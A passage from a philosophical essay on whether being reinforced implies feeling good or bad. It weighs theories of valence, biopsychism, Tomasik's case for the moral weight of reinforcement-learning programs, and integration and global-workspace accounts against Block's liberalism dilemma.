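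Block reported that every description of inputs and outputs he had seen or thought of had one fault or the other. He did not prove that every possible theory fails, so each new account has to be tested against his dilemma. He also allowed that a "universal psychology" covering all creatures with minds would escape the problem, though he thought nobody could yet tell whether such a science was possible.

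The test is easier to use against theories that include too much than against theories that exclude too much. People can point to spinal cords and programs that they think a theory wrongly includes, but to show that a theory wrongly excludes octopuses, they would already have to know that octopuses feel.

### Three accounts of valence

#### Reward and learning

Some philosophers have built theories of pleasure and desire on reward learning. In 1990, Carolyn Morillo drew on research into brain stimulation to propose that pleasure is the brain event that makes an outcome rewarding. Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), argued that reward is the essence of desire. On his theory, to want something is to be organised so that representing it contributes to a signal that drives learning. He treats pleasure as a separate state, a representation that one's desires are being satisfied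 better than one expected.

Morillo's theory excludes the octopus if her reward event is a particular kind of event in mammalian brains, but it probably includes the spinal cord and the program if any event that does the same job counts. Schroeder can avoid the objection more easily, because on his theory a system must represent a thing before it can want it. A spinal cord may represent nothing, in which case it has no desires. But a program that stores an estimate for each option and updates it after each reward arguably represents its options. Whether Schroeder's theory is too liberal therefore depends on how much a system has to do to represent something.

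#### Valence as a representation of value

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, defends evaluativism, the view that valence represents how good or bad something is. He argues that this doesn't require a concept of goodness, just as many animals can sense roughly that one pile contains more things than another without being able to count. The value represented is adaptive value, which concerns what has helped or harmed an organism's ancestors.

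Carruthers holds that valence has three functions. It lets people and animals compare options when deciding what to do. It also corrects their expectations, so if an apple tastes better than expected, the stored value of eating apples goes up. And it helps determine what gets attention. He argues that valence represents value because it carries information about value and this information explains why it performs these functions.

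If a system had to do all three jobs to have valence, it would need much more than a modified reflex, and an isolated spinal cord would very probably fail. But Carruthers says that valence is thought to occur in every organism that can learn about value, which he takes to include almost all living creatures, including snails. Learning therefore seems to be enough. A short program can also raise or lower a stored value when an outcome differs from its prediction. Carruthers could reply that natural selection did not shape the program's rewards, so its stored numbers do not track adaptive value. That reply would also exclude an exact copy of a person that came into existence a moment ago, since the copy has no ancestors. Some theories of representation require only that a state carry useful information, and under these the definition would include both the copy and the program.

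#### Valence as a command

Imperativists hold that valence is a command rather than a description. Carruthers explains that, for Manolo Martínez, the painfulness of pain is a command of the form "less of this!", where "this" is the sensation of damage to the body. Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward extend the idea to pleasant and unpleasant states in general. In their version, the command refers to the whole experience that contains it, so an unpleasant experience in effect commands "less of me!" and a pleasant one "more of me!".

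Carruthers gives several reasons for preferring his own view:

- Appraisals of value and corrections to stored values already explain learning and decision, so the commands add nothing.
- A command to do something ought to involve brain areas that plan action. The evidence instead places valence mainly in parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and in deeper structures such as the ventral striatum and the amygdala.
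- People find it hard to look away from a gruesome accident. If their horror were a command for less of the experience, they should look away at once.

The last two reasons are not conclusive. An imperativist might reply that such an abstract command need not involve the brain areas that plan movement, and that people look at the accident out of curiosity despite a real command to stop.

The dilemma depends largely on what the command is about. Martínez tentatively considered commands directed at things in the world, such as an approaching bear. A spinal cord that raises a leg away from a shock could perhaps contain a very simple command of that sort, which would make the account liberal. If the command must instead refer to an experience, a cord without experiences cannot have valence. The account then avoids liberalism, but it does so by taking experience for granted. To apply it to a snail,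 one would first need to know whether the snail has experiences, and one could not learn that from any amount of reinforcement.

### Separating valence from feeling

Carruthers can accept valence in snails with little discomfort because he does not think that valence has to be conscious. In his main example, someone proofreading a dull article reads the word "island", which stirs a memory, at first unconscious, of a holiday in the Caribbean. The memory's positive valence attracts attention, and the person is suddenly daydreaming about tropical fish. Carruthers reasons that the valence must have been present before the memory became conscious, since it helped to make the memory conscious. He also cites studies in which people learned to like or dislike things through stimuli they were not conscious of.

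This suggests a two-part strategy. Reinforcement, or some richer role in learning and decision, determines whether a state has positive, negative or no valence. A separate theory explains when valence is felt, for instance when the brain broadcasts it widely. Someone who adopts this strategy can accept that a shock to a severed spinal cord has negative valence but deny that it hurts.

Block had already considered a similar division for pain. He suggested that a pain might combine a felt quality with a state defined by its causal role, and noted that frontal lobotomy patients often said they still had pain but no longer minded it. In these patients the sensation seems to survive without much of its usual effect on behaviour. A spinal cord that learned from shocks without feeling them would be the opposite case. The lobotomy reports make it easier to believe that the two parts can separate,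 but they are not direct evidence that the effect can occur without the feeling.

The strategy lets researchers study valence in worms and snails without first deciding whether the animals are conscious, but it makes feeling harder to infer from behaviour. Under the strategy, a rat pressing a lever for brain stimulation shows only that the stimulation has positive valence. To conclude that the rat feels good, researchers also need a theory of consciousness and evidence that the rat satisfies it. Panksepp's comparisons with human reports might provide some of that evidence.

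Block's dilemma applies here too, because a theory of when valence is felt can also be too liberal or too chauvinist. Panksepp, who defines affects as felt, would probably add that calling an unfelt state in a spinal cord "valence" only renames reinforcement. Evaluativists can partly answer this, because they think valence also guides choice and attention. That answer is much less convincing for a spinal cord, which may use its valence only to learn.

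### Grounds for denying feeling

The objection also relies on the claim that the simple cases feel nothing. Block called it a "fixed point" that Bolivia's economy has no mental states, meaning that any theory that implies otherwise must be wrong. Many people would say the same about a severed spinal cord or a short program, but the reasons differ from case to case.

The main reason to deny that the spinal cord has valence is the reports of people with spinal injuries, but these are weak evidence about a cord that is disconnected from the brain.

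According to Block, if the only reason to credit a system with a mind is that someone built it to work like us, then differences between its inner workings and ours are reasons for doubt. This principle applies to a program whose author copied a rule from theories of animal learning, but not to a nematode, which nobody designed to imitate anything. The case against feeling in nematodes therefore needs a different argument.

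The objection usually relies on the judgement that nematodes are too simple to feel. But simplicity counts against feeling only if feeling requires a certain complexity, which is one of the points in dispute. Someone who rejects a theory because it implies that nematodes feel, and then defends this judgement by appealing to a theory with stricter requirements for feeling, is arguing in a circle.

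Block's discussion of universal psychology suggests a way to avoid this. He pointed out that sciences such as genetics and linguistics began with rough, everyday ideas of their subjects and then looked for laws that fitted most of the cases. A science of feeling could likewise start from the judgement that cords feel nothing, and give it up if the best theory of feeling in people and other mammals turned out to include cords. Block expected that many possible creatures would still have no definite status.

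The objection also works without denying that a severed spinal cord feels anything. A person who has no idea whether it does can still notice that finding out the cord can be reinforced did not answer the question. If reinforcement alone leaves the question open for the cord, it also leaves it open for the rat, and other evidence has to settle it. This weaker argument challenges anyone who infers feeling from reinforcement alone. It cannot refute someone who defines feeling by reinforcement, because that person will reply that the cord's learning did answer the question.

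## The view that all simple learners feel

If severed spinal cords, worms and learning programs all feel something, the claim that whatever reinforces a system feels good or bad to it needs no exceptions. Some writers accept part of this view. The psychologist Arthur Reber thinks that every living cell feels, and the writer Brian Tomasik thinks that simple learning programs may feel a little. Reber argues from evolution and Tomasik from the similarity between computers and brains, and neither set out to defend a definition of valence by reinforcement.

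### Feeling in every living cell

In 1892 the biologist Ernst Haeckel gave the name "biopsychism" to the view that all organisms feel. Reber calls his version the cellular basis of consciousness (CBC). He set it out in *The First Minds* (2019) and developed it with the botanist František Baluška. Reber, Miller and colleagues claim in *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023) that "all, but only, living organisms" are conscious and have experiences with valence.

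Reber and his co-authors argue first from continuity. Life on Earth arose once, and evolution rarely discards a trait that works, so if the earliest cells felt, their descendants probably do too. They think it is a mistake to start with human beings, as most scientists do, then look for species with similar behaviour or brains and stop where the resemblance ends.

Reber and colleagues also think that any later starting point is arbitrary. If birds were the first animals to feel, for example, then their immediate ancestors felt nothing, and somebody has to explain what changed in the neurons to produce feeling. Reber and colleagues call this the "Emergentist's Dilemma", and complain that nobody has identified a feature of neurons that could produce it. They admit to a dilemma of their own, since they have to explain how chemistry produced the first feeling cell. They suspect that the cell's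 membrane, internal skeleton and exchange of molecules with its surroundings all contribute, but they don't know how.

The last reason is that a cell has to find food and avoid poison in changing surroundings. Reber and Baluška argue that without feeling, its behaviour would be as fixed as a reflex. The publisher of *The Sentient Cell* (2023), which Reber wrote with Baluška and William Miller, describes unfeeling first cells as "evolutionary dead-ends". Damasio and Damasio (2024) disagree in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, arguing that single cells and plants keep themselves alive by covert sensing and responding, and that feeling comes only with nervous systems.

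In Reber's view, feeling does not depend on learning. If every living cell feels, the cells of a severed spinal cord feel whether or not the leg learns to stay up, and so do the cells of the rat's liver. Reber can therefore accept that there is feeling in the cord without supporting the idea that reinforcement makes a state good or bad.

Reber and colleagues also make a liberalism objection, against integrated information theory, which holds roughly that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts combine information. They reject the theory partly because they think it implies that a beaker of sand becomes conscious when someone shakes it and the grains sort by size. But if common judgement about sand can refute a theory, they need to explain why common judgement about bacteria cannot refute theirs. They could answer that sand is not alive, but they would then have to show that being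 alive matters to feeling.

### Thompson's missing step

Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, looks for a better argument in the enactive approach, which traces the beginnings of mind to the way living things maintain themselves. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts, and it can distinguish conditions that threaten to destroy it from those that help it survive. A bacterium swims straight while the level of a nutrient is rising. When the level falls, it tumbles at random until it happens on a better direction. The nutrient is good for the bacterium regardless of what an observer thinks.

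The philosopher Evan Thompson sets out how someone might get from this to feeling. In outline:

1. Anything that must work to keep itself in existence, and regulates itself accordingly, responds to things as good or bad for it.
2. Every living cell does this.
3. Responding to things as good or bad involves attraction and repulsion, and therefore positive and negative affect.
4. So every living cell has affect, and therefore feels.

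Thompson thinks the third step is the weak one. Attraction might be a felt pull or only a tendency to move in one direction, and the first two steps don't rule out an organism that pursues what is good for it and feels nothing. The biologist Francisco Varela, a founder of the enactive approach, said in 1987 that an amoeba distinguishes what it likes from what it doesn't like, but that he would not credit it with consciousness of pain or pleasure.

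Thompson thinks that to close the gap, biopsychists need to show that feeling explains cells' behavior better than mere responsiveness does. He does not think they have shown this, but he also finds the case for restricting feeling to animals inconclusive, so he leaves the question open.

### Tomasik's argument about learning programs

In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues from three premises that existing programs that learn from numerical rewards have very small but nonzero moral importance.

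Tomasik thinks that sentience comes in degrees. In his view everything is physical, and "conscious" is a category people apply to physical processes, much as they apply "face" to shapes. Two dots and a line look slightly like a face, and a very simple process can be slightly like a mind. He imagines a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. It picks out whichever reading is furthest from its usual level of reward, sends that reading to the rest of its program, stores it and reports it on request. The robot roughly satisfies a leading theory of consciousness, yet most people would say that it feels nothing. Tomasik calls it marginally sentient. He says that a trivial system could be built to pass any single test for sentience, so he would apply many tests and count a system that passes only a few as less conscious.

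He adds an argument from evolution. If sentience appeared all at once, two completely unconscious parents must at some time have had a child that grew up fully conscious, which seems unlikely when parents and children differ so little. This is a good reason to expect a gradual change, but it doesn't show that the change goes back to the beginning of life. Flight in birds also evolved gradually, with no flightless pair hatching a chick that flew well, but it doesn't follow that birds' remote ancestors in the sea could fly slightly. Reber's argument from continuity has the same gap. Mallatt and Feinberg point out in their reply to Reber, *Consciousness is not inherent in but emergent from life*, that evolution often produces new features.

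Tomasik's second premise is that learning programs capture, in simplified form, something that animal brains do. His main evidence is that the signals of dopamine neurons match those that many learning programs use. He concedes that some programs also use methods that no brain is likely to use.

The third premise is that these operations bear on welfare. Resemblance alone would not show this, since people and computers can both add, and nobody thinks that addition matters morally. Tomasik argues that reward is different because it gives the program goals. He suggests that the reward itself is a better candidate for pleasure than the learning signal, because a trained animal's burst of dopamine comes at the cue that predicts food, while people know from their own experience that the main pleasure comes from eating.

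He concludes that present programs matter a little. He guesses that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more per learning step than a program does, though he says he made the number up. Since a computer can run thousands of steps in the time a fly takes for one, the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect.

For readers who think a thing is either conscious or not, Tomasik replaces the degree to which it is sentient with the probability that it is sentient. Someone who gives a program a tiny chance of feeling should give its welfare a tiny weight. This reasoning may justify some caution, but it isn't evidence that programs feel.

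One difficulty that Tomasik raises himself concerns the sign of the reward. A program learning to balance a pole might receive 0 at each step while the pole stands and −1 when it falls. Suppose that it runs for a fixed number of steps, *T*, and that its programmer adds the same large number, *c*, to every reward. The new total is

Σ(*r* + *c*) = *Tc* + Σ*r*

where *r* is the original reward at each step. The extra *Tc* is the same whatever the program does, so the best way to act has not changed, although every reward is now positive. Tomasik finds it absurd that this could turn suffering into happiness. He considers whether a bad state is one that the program would rather end, or one that it avoids rather than seeks, but neither test gives a clear answer for the pole-balancer. So even someone who grants that the program has feelings cannot tell from its behaviour whether they are good or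 bad.

### Life or computation

The two views disagree about whether a program could feel. Reber and his co-authors require a membrane, some apparatus throughout the cell for receiving and assessing information, and a memory, and they say that only living cells have all three. A robot could have a casing, a processor and a memory, so to exclude it they must add that the living material itself matters. Tomasik rejects that idea. He argues that appealing to brain chemistry doesn't explain why people are puzzled by their own consciousness, and that a machine running the same algorithms would report the same puzzlement. He thinks denying the machine experience would be chauvinistic. Thompson sets the question of artificial sentience aside.

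If Reber is right, spinal cords, worms and plants are no longer counterexamples to the claim that every reinforcer feels good or bad. But a program that learns from rewards is still a counterexample, because he holds that it feels nothing. His view therefore answers only part of the liberalism objection.

Tomasik could accept the whole list, but his view extends well beyond learners. He points out that a person whose brain stopped learning from reward would still have feelings, and he is willing to give some weight to programs that pursue goals without learning, such as route planners. He even considers protein folding, in which a protein tends towards a state of low energy. Like Reber, then, he does not treat learning from consequences as the boundary of feeling.

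### The case against feeling in cells and plants

Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, a group of biologists, make the most detailed criticism of Reber's position in *Debunking a myth* (2020). They say that he treats a cell's chemical receptors as if they were conscious perception, and that he wrongly assumes behaviour must be either rigid or conscious. As a counterexample they describe an experiment in which amoebas and human cancer cells found their way through mazes. The cells broke down the attractant around them, which created a gradient that led towards the source. This simple mechanism accounts for behaviour that looks like foresight.

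Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about bacteria in *Cell consciousness*. A few chemical reactions determine which way a bacterium swims, and a fairly simple set of equations describes them. In their view, this leaves no room for conscious choice. If the argument is that nothing with a complete mechanical explanation can feel, it could rule out human feeling too, because human brains may turn out to have such an explanation. Thompson's version works better. If the reactions explain the swimming, then the swimming is no reason to think that the bacterium also feels. People have other grounds for attributing feeling to brains, starting with their own experience, but nothing comparable for bacteria.

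The dispute over plants is partly about anaesthetics. Reber and colleagues ask why a plant would respond to anaesthetics, or make its own when wounded, if it felt no pain. Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson answer in *Anesthetics and plants* (2020) that these substances act on ion channels and other molecules found in almost every organism, so the plant's response is not evidence of pain. Ethylene, one of the supposed painkillers, also regulates growth throughout a plant's life. According to Robinson and colleagues, many of the plant-made drugs that numb animals are poisons against animals that eat the plant, and a cell releases them only when it bursts and dies.

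These replies remove much of the positive evidence for feeling in cells and plants, but they are less effective as proof that it is absent. For example, Mallatt and colleagues argue that Pavlovian conditioning does not require consciousness because an isolated spinal cord can be conditioned. They acknowledge that they are adopting the dominant view that the cord is not conscious. That is reasonable when arguing with most scientists, but it has no force against Reber, who thinks that the cord's cells feel.

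### Self-stimulation as evidence

If every organism feels, a rat feels whether or not it presses a lever to send current to its brain, so the pressing is no evidence that it feels. An observation supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. Someone who believes that anything reinforceable must feel has decided before any experiment that rats feel, and that worms and perhaps computer programs do too.

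A defender can reply that the experiments would still show what the rat feels. A biopsychist could read Olds's separate approach and avoidance sites as a map of where stimulation feels good and where it feels bad. Someone who thinks sentience comes in degrees could also ask how strongly the rat feels, and might treat the pain it endures to reach the current as a clue.

However, the map depends on a link between approach and good feeling. The former addicts worked for morphine they could not feel, which suggests that this link is uncertain even in people. The defender also has to say whose feeling the map records. Whether the rat presses depends on the systems that control its paws, and if every cell feels, the cells under the electrode might feel something quite different.

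### Several subjects in one body

The same question arises for the spinal cord. When experimenters cut a rat's cord, the lower part can learn from shocks. Anyone who says the lower part feels the shocks has to say whether it had feelings of its own before the cut. If it did, an intact rat contains at least two subjects, and presumably so does a person. If it didn't, the cut created a new subject, which is odd because it added nothing to the lower cord.

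Tomasik accepts that parts of a brain may be "conscious to themselves". He says people don't notice the feelings of these parts for much the same reason that they don't notice a stranger's, since the feelings never reach the systems that speak, remember and deliberate. He mentions midazolam, a sedative that blocks the formation of memories. Patients given it during an endoscopy sometimes moan or scream with pain and afterwards remember nothing. This shows that a person can suffer without later reporting it, but not that a part of a person can suffer while the rest does not, because the screaming patient is a whole person with a working brain.

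Tomasik also thinks there is no precise number of subjects, since people decide where one agent ends and another begins. Reber can't say this as easily, because he treats a cell's consciousness as a plain fact about the cell. Reber and colleagues describe human minds as aggregates of the consciousness of individual cells. Mallatt and colleagues object that brain injuries reduce a person's consciousness, whereas losing cells elsewhere in the body does not. They report Reber's answer that the body's cells "turned over" consciousness to the nervous system when it evolved, while keeping their own. Reber calls this answer speculative, and Mallatt and colleagues call it probably untestable.

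Critics have also objected that reflexes and other unconscious processes would be impossible if every nerve cell were conscious. This is not a serious problem for Reber, because a neuron might feel something the person does not. But the same reply makes his theory much less useful for judging what animals feel. A rat made up entirely of contented cells might still feel nothing as a rat, and Panksepp and his critics disagree about what the rat feels, not what its cells feel.

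### Evidence that could count against the view

Little that happens inside a cell could refute Reber's theory. When biologists explain a cell's behaviour by chemistry, he can say that they have found the chemistry of feeling. Reber and colleagues describe consciousness as private by definition and therefore "unsuited to outside measurement". If so, experiments on bacteria can't confirm the theory either, and the learning and navigation the group cites lose much of their value as evidence.

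Research on people is more promising. Experimenters can compare a person's brain activity when they report feeling something with their brain activity when they respond to a stimulus but report nothing. If the difference consistently lay in some process that single cells cannot carry out, a theory built on that process would explain human feeling without attributing feeling to cells. Reber could still say that cells feel in some other way, but his only remaining reason would be continuity. But Thompson notes that if anaesthetics turned out to work in all organisms by acting specifically on sentience, a cell's response to them would be real evidence that it feels.

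Tomasik's first premise is partly a proposal about how to use the word "conscious", which no experiment can refute. His other premises are easier to test. He allows that liking and learning depend on different brain regions. If liking turned out to need a process that learning programs lack, the programs would resemble brains only in how they learn, and the case for giving them moral weight would be much weaker, even for someone who agrees that sentience comes in degrees.

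## The view that feeling requires integration or global broadcast

According to several theories of consciousness, feeling requires a process that simple systems may lack. A reinforcer would then feel good or bad only if its effects entered a system that combines an organism's signals, shares information widely, or represents its own states, depending on the theory.

A rule that separates the rat from the severed spinal cord is easy to invent. For example, the rule that feeling requires a skull includes the rat and excludes the cord, the nematode and the program, but nobody has any other reason to believe it. A useful rule needs independent evidence, which might come from experiments that compare what people feel with what affects them without being felt. It must also be one that a programmer couldn't deliberately satisfy in a few hundred lines of code.

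### Combining targets, actions and needs

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, begins with a jellyfish that has four semi-independent pacemakers and no central brain. It can change direction in response to what it senses, but Merker sees no reason to think that it experiences anything. He attributes this apparent lack of experience to the absence of a particular arrangement of neurons, not to the animal's simplicity. He therefore rejects the idea that consciousness appears once a nervous system reaches a certain size.

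Merker's arrangement links three decisions: what to aim at, what to do, and which need matters most. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review, explains that each can be defined separately but that they affect one another. A thirsty deer looks for water, but if it sees a wolf at the pool, it has a new target, a new action and a more urgent need. Merker thinks animals do best when one system makes these decisions together.

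Merker places this system in the upper brainstem, between the hypothalamus, which deals with the animal's needs, and the roof of the midbrain. The superior colliculus, in that roof, contains stacked maps of space for sight, hearing and touch. Merker traces the arrangement to the evolution of mobile eyes. When an eye turns in its socket, the same spot on the retina corresponds to a different direction from the body, so the brain has to keep realigning its senses. Once it could do that, linking the eyes to the animal's needs let the animal look for whatever it currently lacked.

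This rule gives a principled way to distinguish the rat from the cord. The current in Olds's rats acted on or near one end of the system, whereas a shock to a severed cord cannot reach the system. Under the rule, feeling belongs to an animal whose hypothalamus works with the rest of the system, not to the hypothalamus alone, which would have no targets to choose between.

Merker draws on varied evidence, including the purposeful behaviour of mammals that have lost the cortex and signs of consciousness in children born without one. His proposal builds on the epilepsy surgery of Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, whose 1954 book drew on 750 operations. They removed large areas of cortex under local anaesthetic while the patients went on talking, and the removals never interrupted consciousness. An absence seizure, by contrast, may consist of little more than a lapse of consciousness. It begins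 in both hemispheres at once, and Penfield and Jasper never produced its full electrical pattern by stimulating the cortex. They concluded that a central system in the upper brainstem plays a key part in consciousness.

Nobody collected this evidence in order to rule out feeling in spinal cords. The operations and seizures are better evidence that consciousness needs the upper brainstem than that the upper brainstem is enough, since the patients kept the rest of their cortex. To show that it is enough, Merker needs the evidence from animals and children without a cortex, and a critic can ask whether being awake and active amounts to feeling anything. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, agrees that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but distinguishes wakefulness from phenomenal consciousness. *Towards a comparative science of emotion*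 describes Merker's position as a minority view, since most researchers think that the upper brainstem enables experience but that experience doesn't arise there.

### The insect version

*What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (Barron and Klein, 2016) extends Merker's theory to insects. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2022) reconstructs Barron and Klein's reasoning as an argument from analogy. The vertebrate midbrain models the moving animal in its surroundings, and so does the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain. If the midbrain's model is enough for experience, the insect's probably is too. Any doubts about Merker's claim therefore also apply to this argument.

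Merker himself stressed a difference between the two kinds of animal. An ant's body can survive without its brain. With suitable stimulation, it can still perform many of its complex behaviours, because clusters of nerve cells along the body control them. He doubted that an insect's brain necessarily has central command.

Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, ask what a brain would have to compute. A foraging bee must choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators and decide when to go home, although her foraging pays off only when she gets back to the hive. Klein and Barron propose that her brain estimates, for each action *a*, a list of expected values, one for each of her *n* objectives:

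**Q**(*a*) = (*q*₁(*a*), *q*₂(*a*), …, *q*ₙ(*a*))

They doubt that a bee could simply add the values up. Suppose a colony needs nectar and pollen equally, so that a trip is worth only as much as the smaller of the two amounts. One patch of flowers offers only 4 units of nectar, another offers only 4 of pollen, and a third offers 1.5 of each. The third is best. If a bee gives nectar a fixed positive weight *w*₁ and pollen a fixed positive weight *w*₂, the patches score 4*w*₁, 4*w*₂ and 1.5(*w*₁ + *w*₂). The larger of 4*w*₁ and 4*w*₂ is always at least 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂), so a bee that adds weighted values never chooses the third patch.

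To produce the lists, the brain must put sights, movements, bodily needs and remembered values into a common framework. Klein and Barron call whatever does this a phenomenal interface. In insects, part of its work is to cancel the changes in view caused by the insect's own turning, using a copy of the command to turn. They argue that the result is a representation of the world "from here", in which things matter according to the animal's condition. For example, flies can learn about food only when they are hungry. Klein and Barron think this combination has the basic structure of subjective experience.

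Learning is not part of the theory. The interface estimates values, and other processes choose an action and update the values after a reward. On this view, reinforcement does not make a state felt and is not a reliable sign of feeling, because a system could learn from consequences without an interface.

Klein and Barron reach roughly that verdict on the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The worm values food cues less after it has eaten, and its drives inhibit one another, but they argue that these processes run largely in parallel. The worm could weigh its needs only by something like the fixed sums that fail for the bee. In *The Conscious Nematode* (2023), Becerra, Calixto and Orio reopen the question by looking for hallmarks of minimal consciousness in the same species. Søvik and Perry (2016), commenting on the insect argument, propose a looser rule, which requires a centralised nervous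 system that can integrate sensory information and motor output. The worm might already meet that requirement.

Klein and Barron openly begin by assuming that activity in certain structures is sufficient for consciousness. They compare themselves with the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who explained why some genes are inherited together by assuming that chromosomes had something to do with heredity, without knowing how. Morgan could test his explanation by counting which traits appeared together in the offspring of fruit flies, but Klein and Barron cannot test for feeling in this way. Their evidence is the resemblance between what an interface does and what experience is like, so a sceptic can accept everything they report about how bees navigate and still ask why bees must feel anything.

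### Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria

The neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt, one of Reber's critics, also look for integration, but they use separate criteria for perception and for emotion. In *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, they assume that an animal consciously perceives its surroundings if its brain combines detailed maps from several senses, and that it has good and bad feelings if it can learn complex new behaviour from reward and punishment.

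The criterion for feeling is what Mallatt and colleagues call global operant learning, in which an animal learns a new behaviour that uses its whole body. In their example, a rat learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. They restrict the criterion to global learning because they accept that simple operant learning can occur without consciousness. Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods meet the criterion, but an isolated spinal cord and a nematode do not.

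*Subjectivity "Demystified"* argues that if an animal reacts to a reward and later shows by complex behaviour that it remembers the reward, it must have felt the reward in the first place. This doesn't follow, because a system can store the effect of a reward without having felt it, as a program does when it saves a number. Feinberg and Mallatt could answer that complex behaviour needs more than a stored number, but then they would need to explain why complexity makes the reward felt.

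They then studied the brains of the animals that qualified and listed the features those brains share. *Consciousness in Jawless Fishes* summarises these as many-layered brains, maps of the senses, links between the senses and between brain regions, and attention. If the criteria are right, the list could help researchers find out how feeling works. It cannot confirm the criteria, because the same criteria were used to choose which brains to compare. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* now calls the starting points tentative hypotheses that future discoveries could refute.

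A rule of this kind is hard to apply to borderline cases such as the sea slug. The slug has a circuit that labels stimuli as rewarding or aversive, drives approach or withdrawal, and strengthens memories of the stimuli. According to *Consciousness at sea*, Feinberg and Mallatt suspect that the circuit has too few neurons to produce true feelings. They may be right, but a minimum number of neurons would need a justification, and Merker's jellyfish failed the test for a different reason.

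### Every circuit integrates something

A single neuron adds up signals from many others. A severed spinal cord must combine information about the leg's position with information about the shock, because otherwise the rats could not have learned to hold the leg up. So to exclude any of the cases with nervous systems, the claim that feeling requires integration has to specify an amount or kind of integration.

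The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory quantifies integration as Φ (phi), which is roughly how much more the parts of a physical system constrain its past and future states together than they would if the system were divided at its weakest point. Φ is zero if signals travel only forwards through the system, and usually above zero if they can loop back. According to the theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the most Φ is conscious.

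The theory doesn't draw the line that the objection calls for. Tononi accepts that a light detector made of two interacting elements could have a trace of experience. The grey matter of the spinal cord is full of loops, so a severed cord may have some experience too. The cut might even make it conscious in its own right, because it would no longer overlap with a larger system that had more Φ. On this theory, experience depends on physical wiring, and a standard computer chip has very little Φ, so a program running on it feels almost nothing, however clever it is.

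The theory gives no reason to say that only systems with more Φ than a severed cord have feelings, and even a high threshold would not exclude every unintelligent system. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described large arrays of simple logic gates that would have more Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi replied that such a system would be conscious. His supporters can reject the everyday judgement about logic gates, as Reber rejects the one about bacteria, but they can't then use the theory to defend the everyday judgement that severed spinal cords don't feel.

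Merker, and Klein and Barron, specify which kind of integration feeling requires. They face Block's dilemma, because their view could count too many systems as feeling, or too few, depending on how abstractly they describe that integration. Klein and Barron call the computation that the interface performs π and say that nobody yet knows exactly what it is. They want a description general enough to cover sighted people, blind people and insects. They also say that a room-cleaning robot probably doesn't perform π, even if the words "movement", "self-location" and "world-mapping" apply to it, because it solves these problems in a different way.

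They treat deep reinforcement learning, in which large artificial neural networks learn from reward, with similar caution. They note a close relationship between what these programs do and what an interface does, but say that existing programs are mostly feedforward and much less efficient than brains. They leave open whether any artificial system has an interface. The two differences they cite are real, but whether either matters to feeling depends on π.

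A programmer could easily meet the published description. A simulated bee on a grid could keep track of its heading, correct for its own turns, store the value of each patch of flowers, and list the nectar and pollen expected from each move. Choosing by the smaller amount would take one more line of code. Merker's three decisions are no harder to imitate, and roboticists have begun to build richer versions. *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* (2026) describes a robot that learns to distinguish itself from its surroundings, and outlines plans to add motivational systems modelled partly on the hypothalamus and the basal ganglia. Defenders of the rule can accept that such machines feel, or say that they lack the right kind of integration, a claim that will be hard to assess until someone specifies what π is.

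### Global broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that information becomes conscious when a global workspace in the brain makes it available to all the brain's specialised unconscious processes at once. Someone who consciously sees a red light can brake, mention it to a passenger and remember it later. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed the theory further with brain imaging.

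Of the rules in this group, this one has the best support from experiments on people, who can be shown the same picture with and without consciously seeing it. *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* (Rolls, 2020) describes an experiment in which faces appeared for 16 milliseconds, followed immediately by another image that masked them. People did not consciously see the faces but identified them at better than chance. In macaques, neurons in the part of the cortex that recognises objects fired for about 30 milliseconds in response to these faces. When the mask was delayed by another 20 milliseconds, the neurons fired for about 50 milliseconds, and people were more likely to see the face. Imaging studies likewise find more extensive activity, often including the prefrontal cortex, when people report an experience.

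But the experiments compare what people report with what they don't. Reporting something requires the brain to make it available for speech, so some of the extra brain activity may come from reporting and not from the experience. Most of the experiments also concern seeing, whereas the liberalism objection concerns pleasure and distress.

Requiring global broadcast gives the expected answer that the spinal cord does not feel, because it is cut off from nearly everything it could broadcast to. Stimulating the hypothalamus feels good if the effects reach the workspace, so the hypothalamus meets the requirement only indirectly. Recent versions of the theory place the workspace largely in the cortex, which Panksepp would not accept.

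Rolls objects that global workspace theory gives no criterion for what counts as "global". People can drive a short way while absorbed in a conversation and later report no experience of the driving, although it must have involved much seeing and moving. He also recalls that his colleague Larry Weiskrantz, who studied blindsight, asked him each morning how he was. When Rolls answered "Fine, Larry", Weiskrantz would tell him that he had no right to say so, because he had not reflected on it. On this view, even speech can occur without the relevant kind of consciousness. A supporter of the theory could reply that the driver did see the road but forgot it.

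Carruthers, who defends a version of the workspace theory, argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether a state only partly similar to ours is phenomenally conscious, as there may be none about whether a very thick soup is a stew. A monkey's brain, for example, broadcasts information in some ways like a human brain and in other ways differently. People get the idea of phenomenal consciousness from their own case, and in his view nothing settles whether it extends to the monkey's states. He thinks that little is lost, because scientists can still find out everything about how the animal's mind works. But if he is right, the theory cannot confirm that the rat feels pleasure.

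A small program can broadcast information through one shared variable that all its parts can read, and Tomasik's imaginary robot already had something similar. Dehaene and his colleagues have discussed machine consciousness in terms of two capacities, global availability and self-monitoring. *Conscious machines: defining questions*, a published reply, objects that neither is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Supporters of the theory could require a minimum number of connected processes, but they would then need the criterion that Rolls says is missing.

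### Thoughts about one's own states

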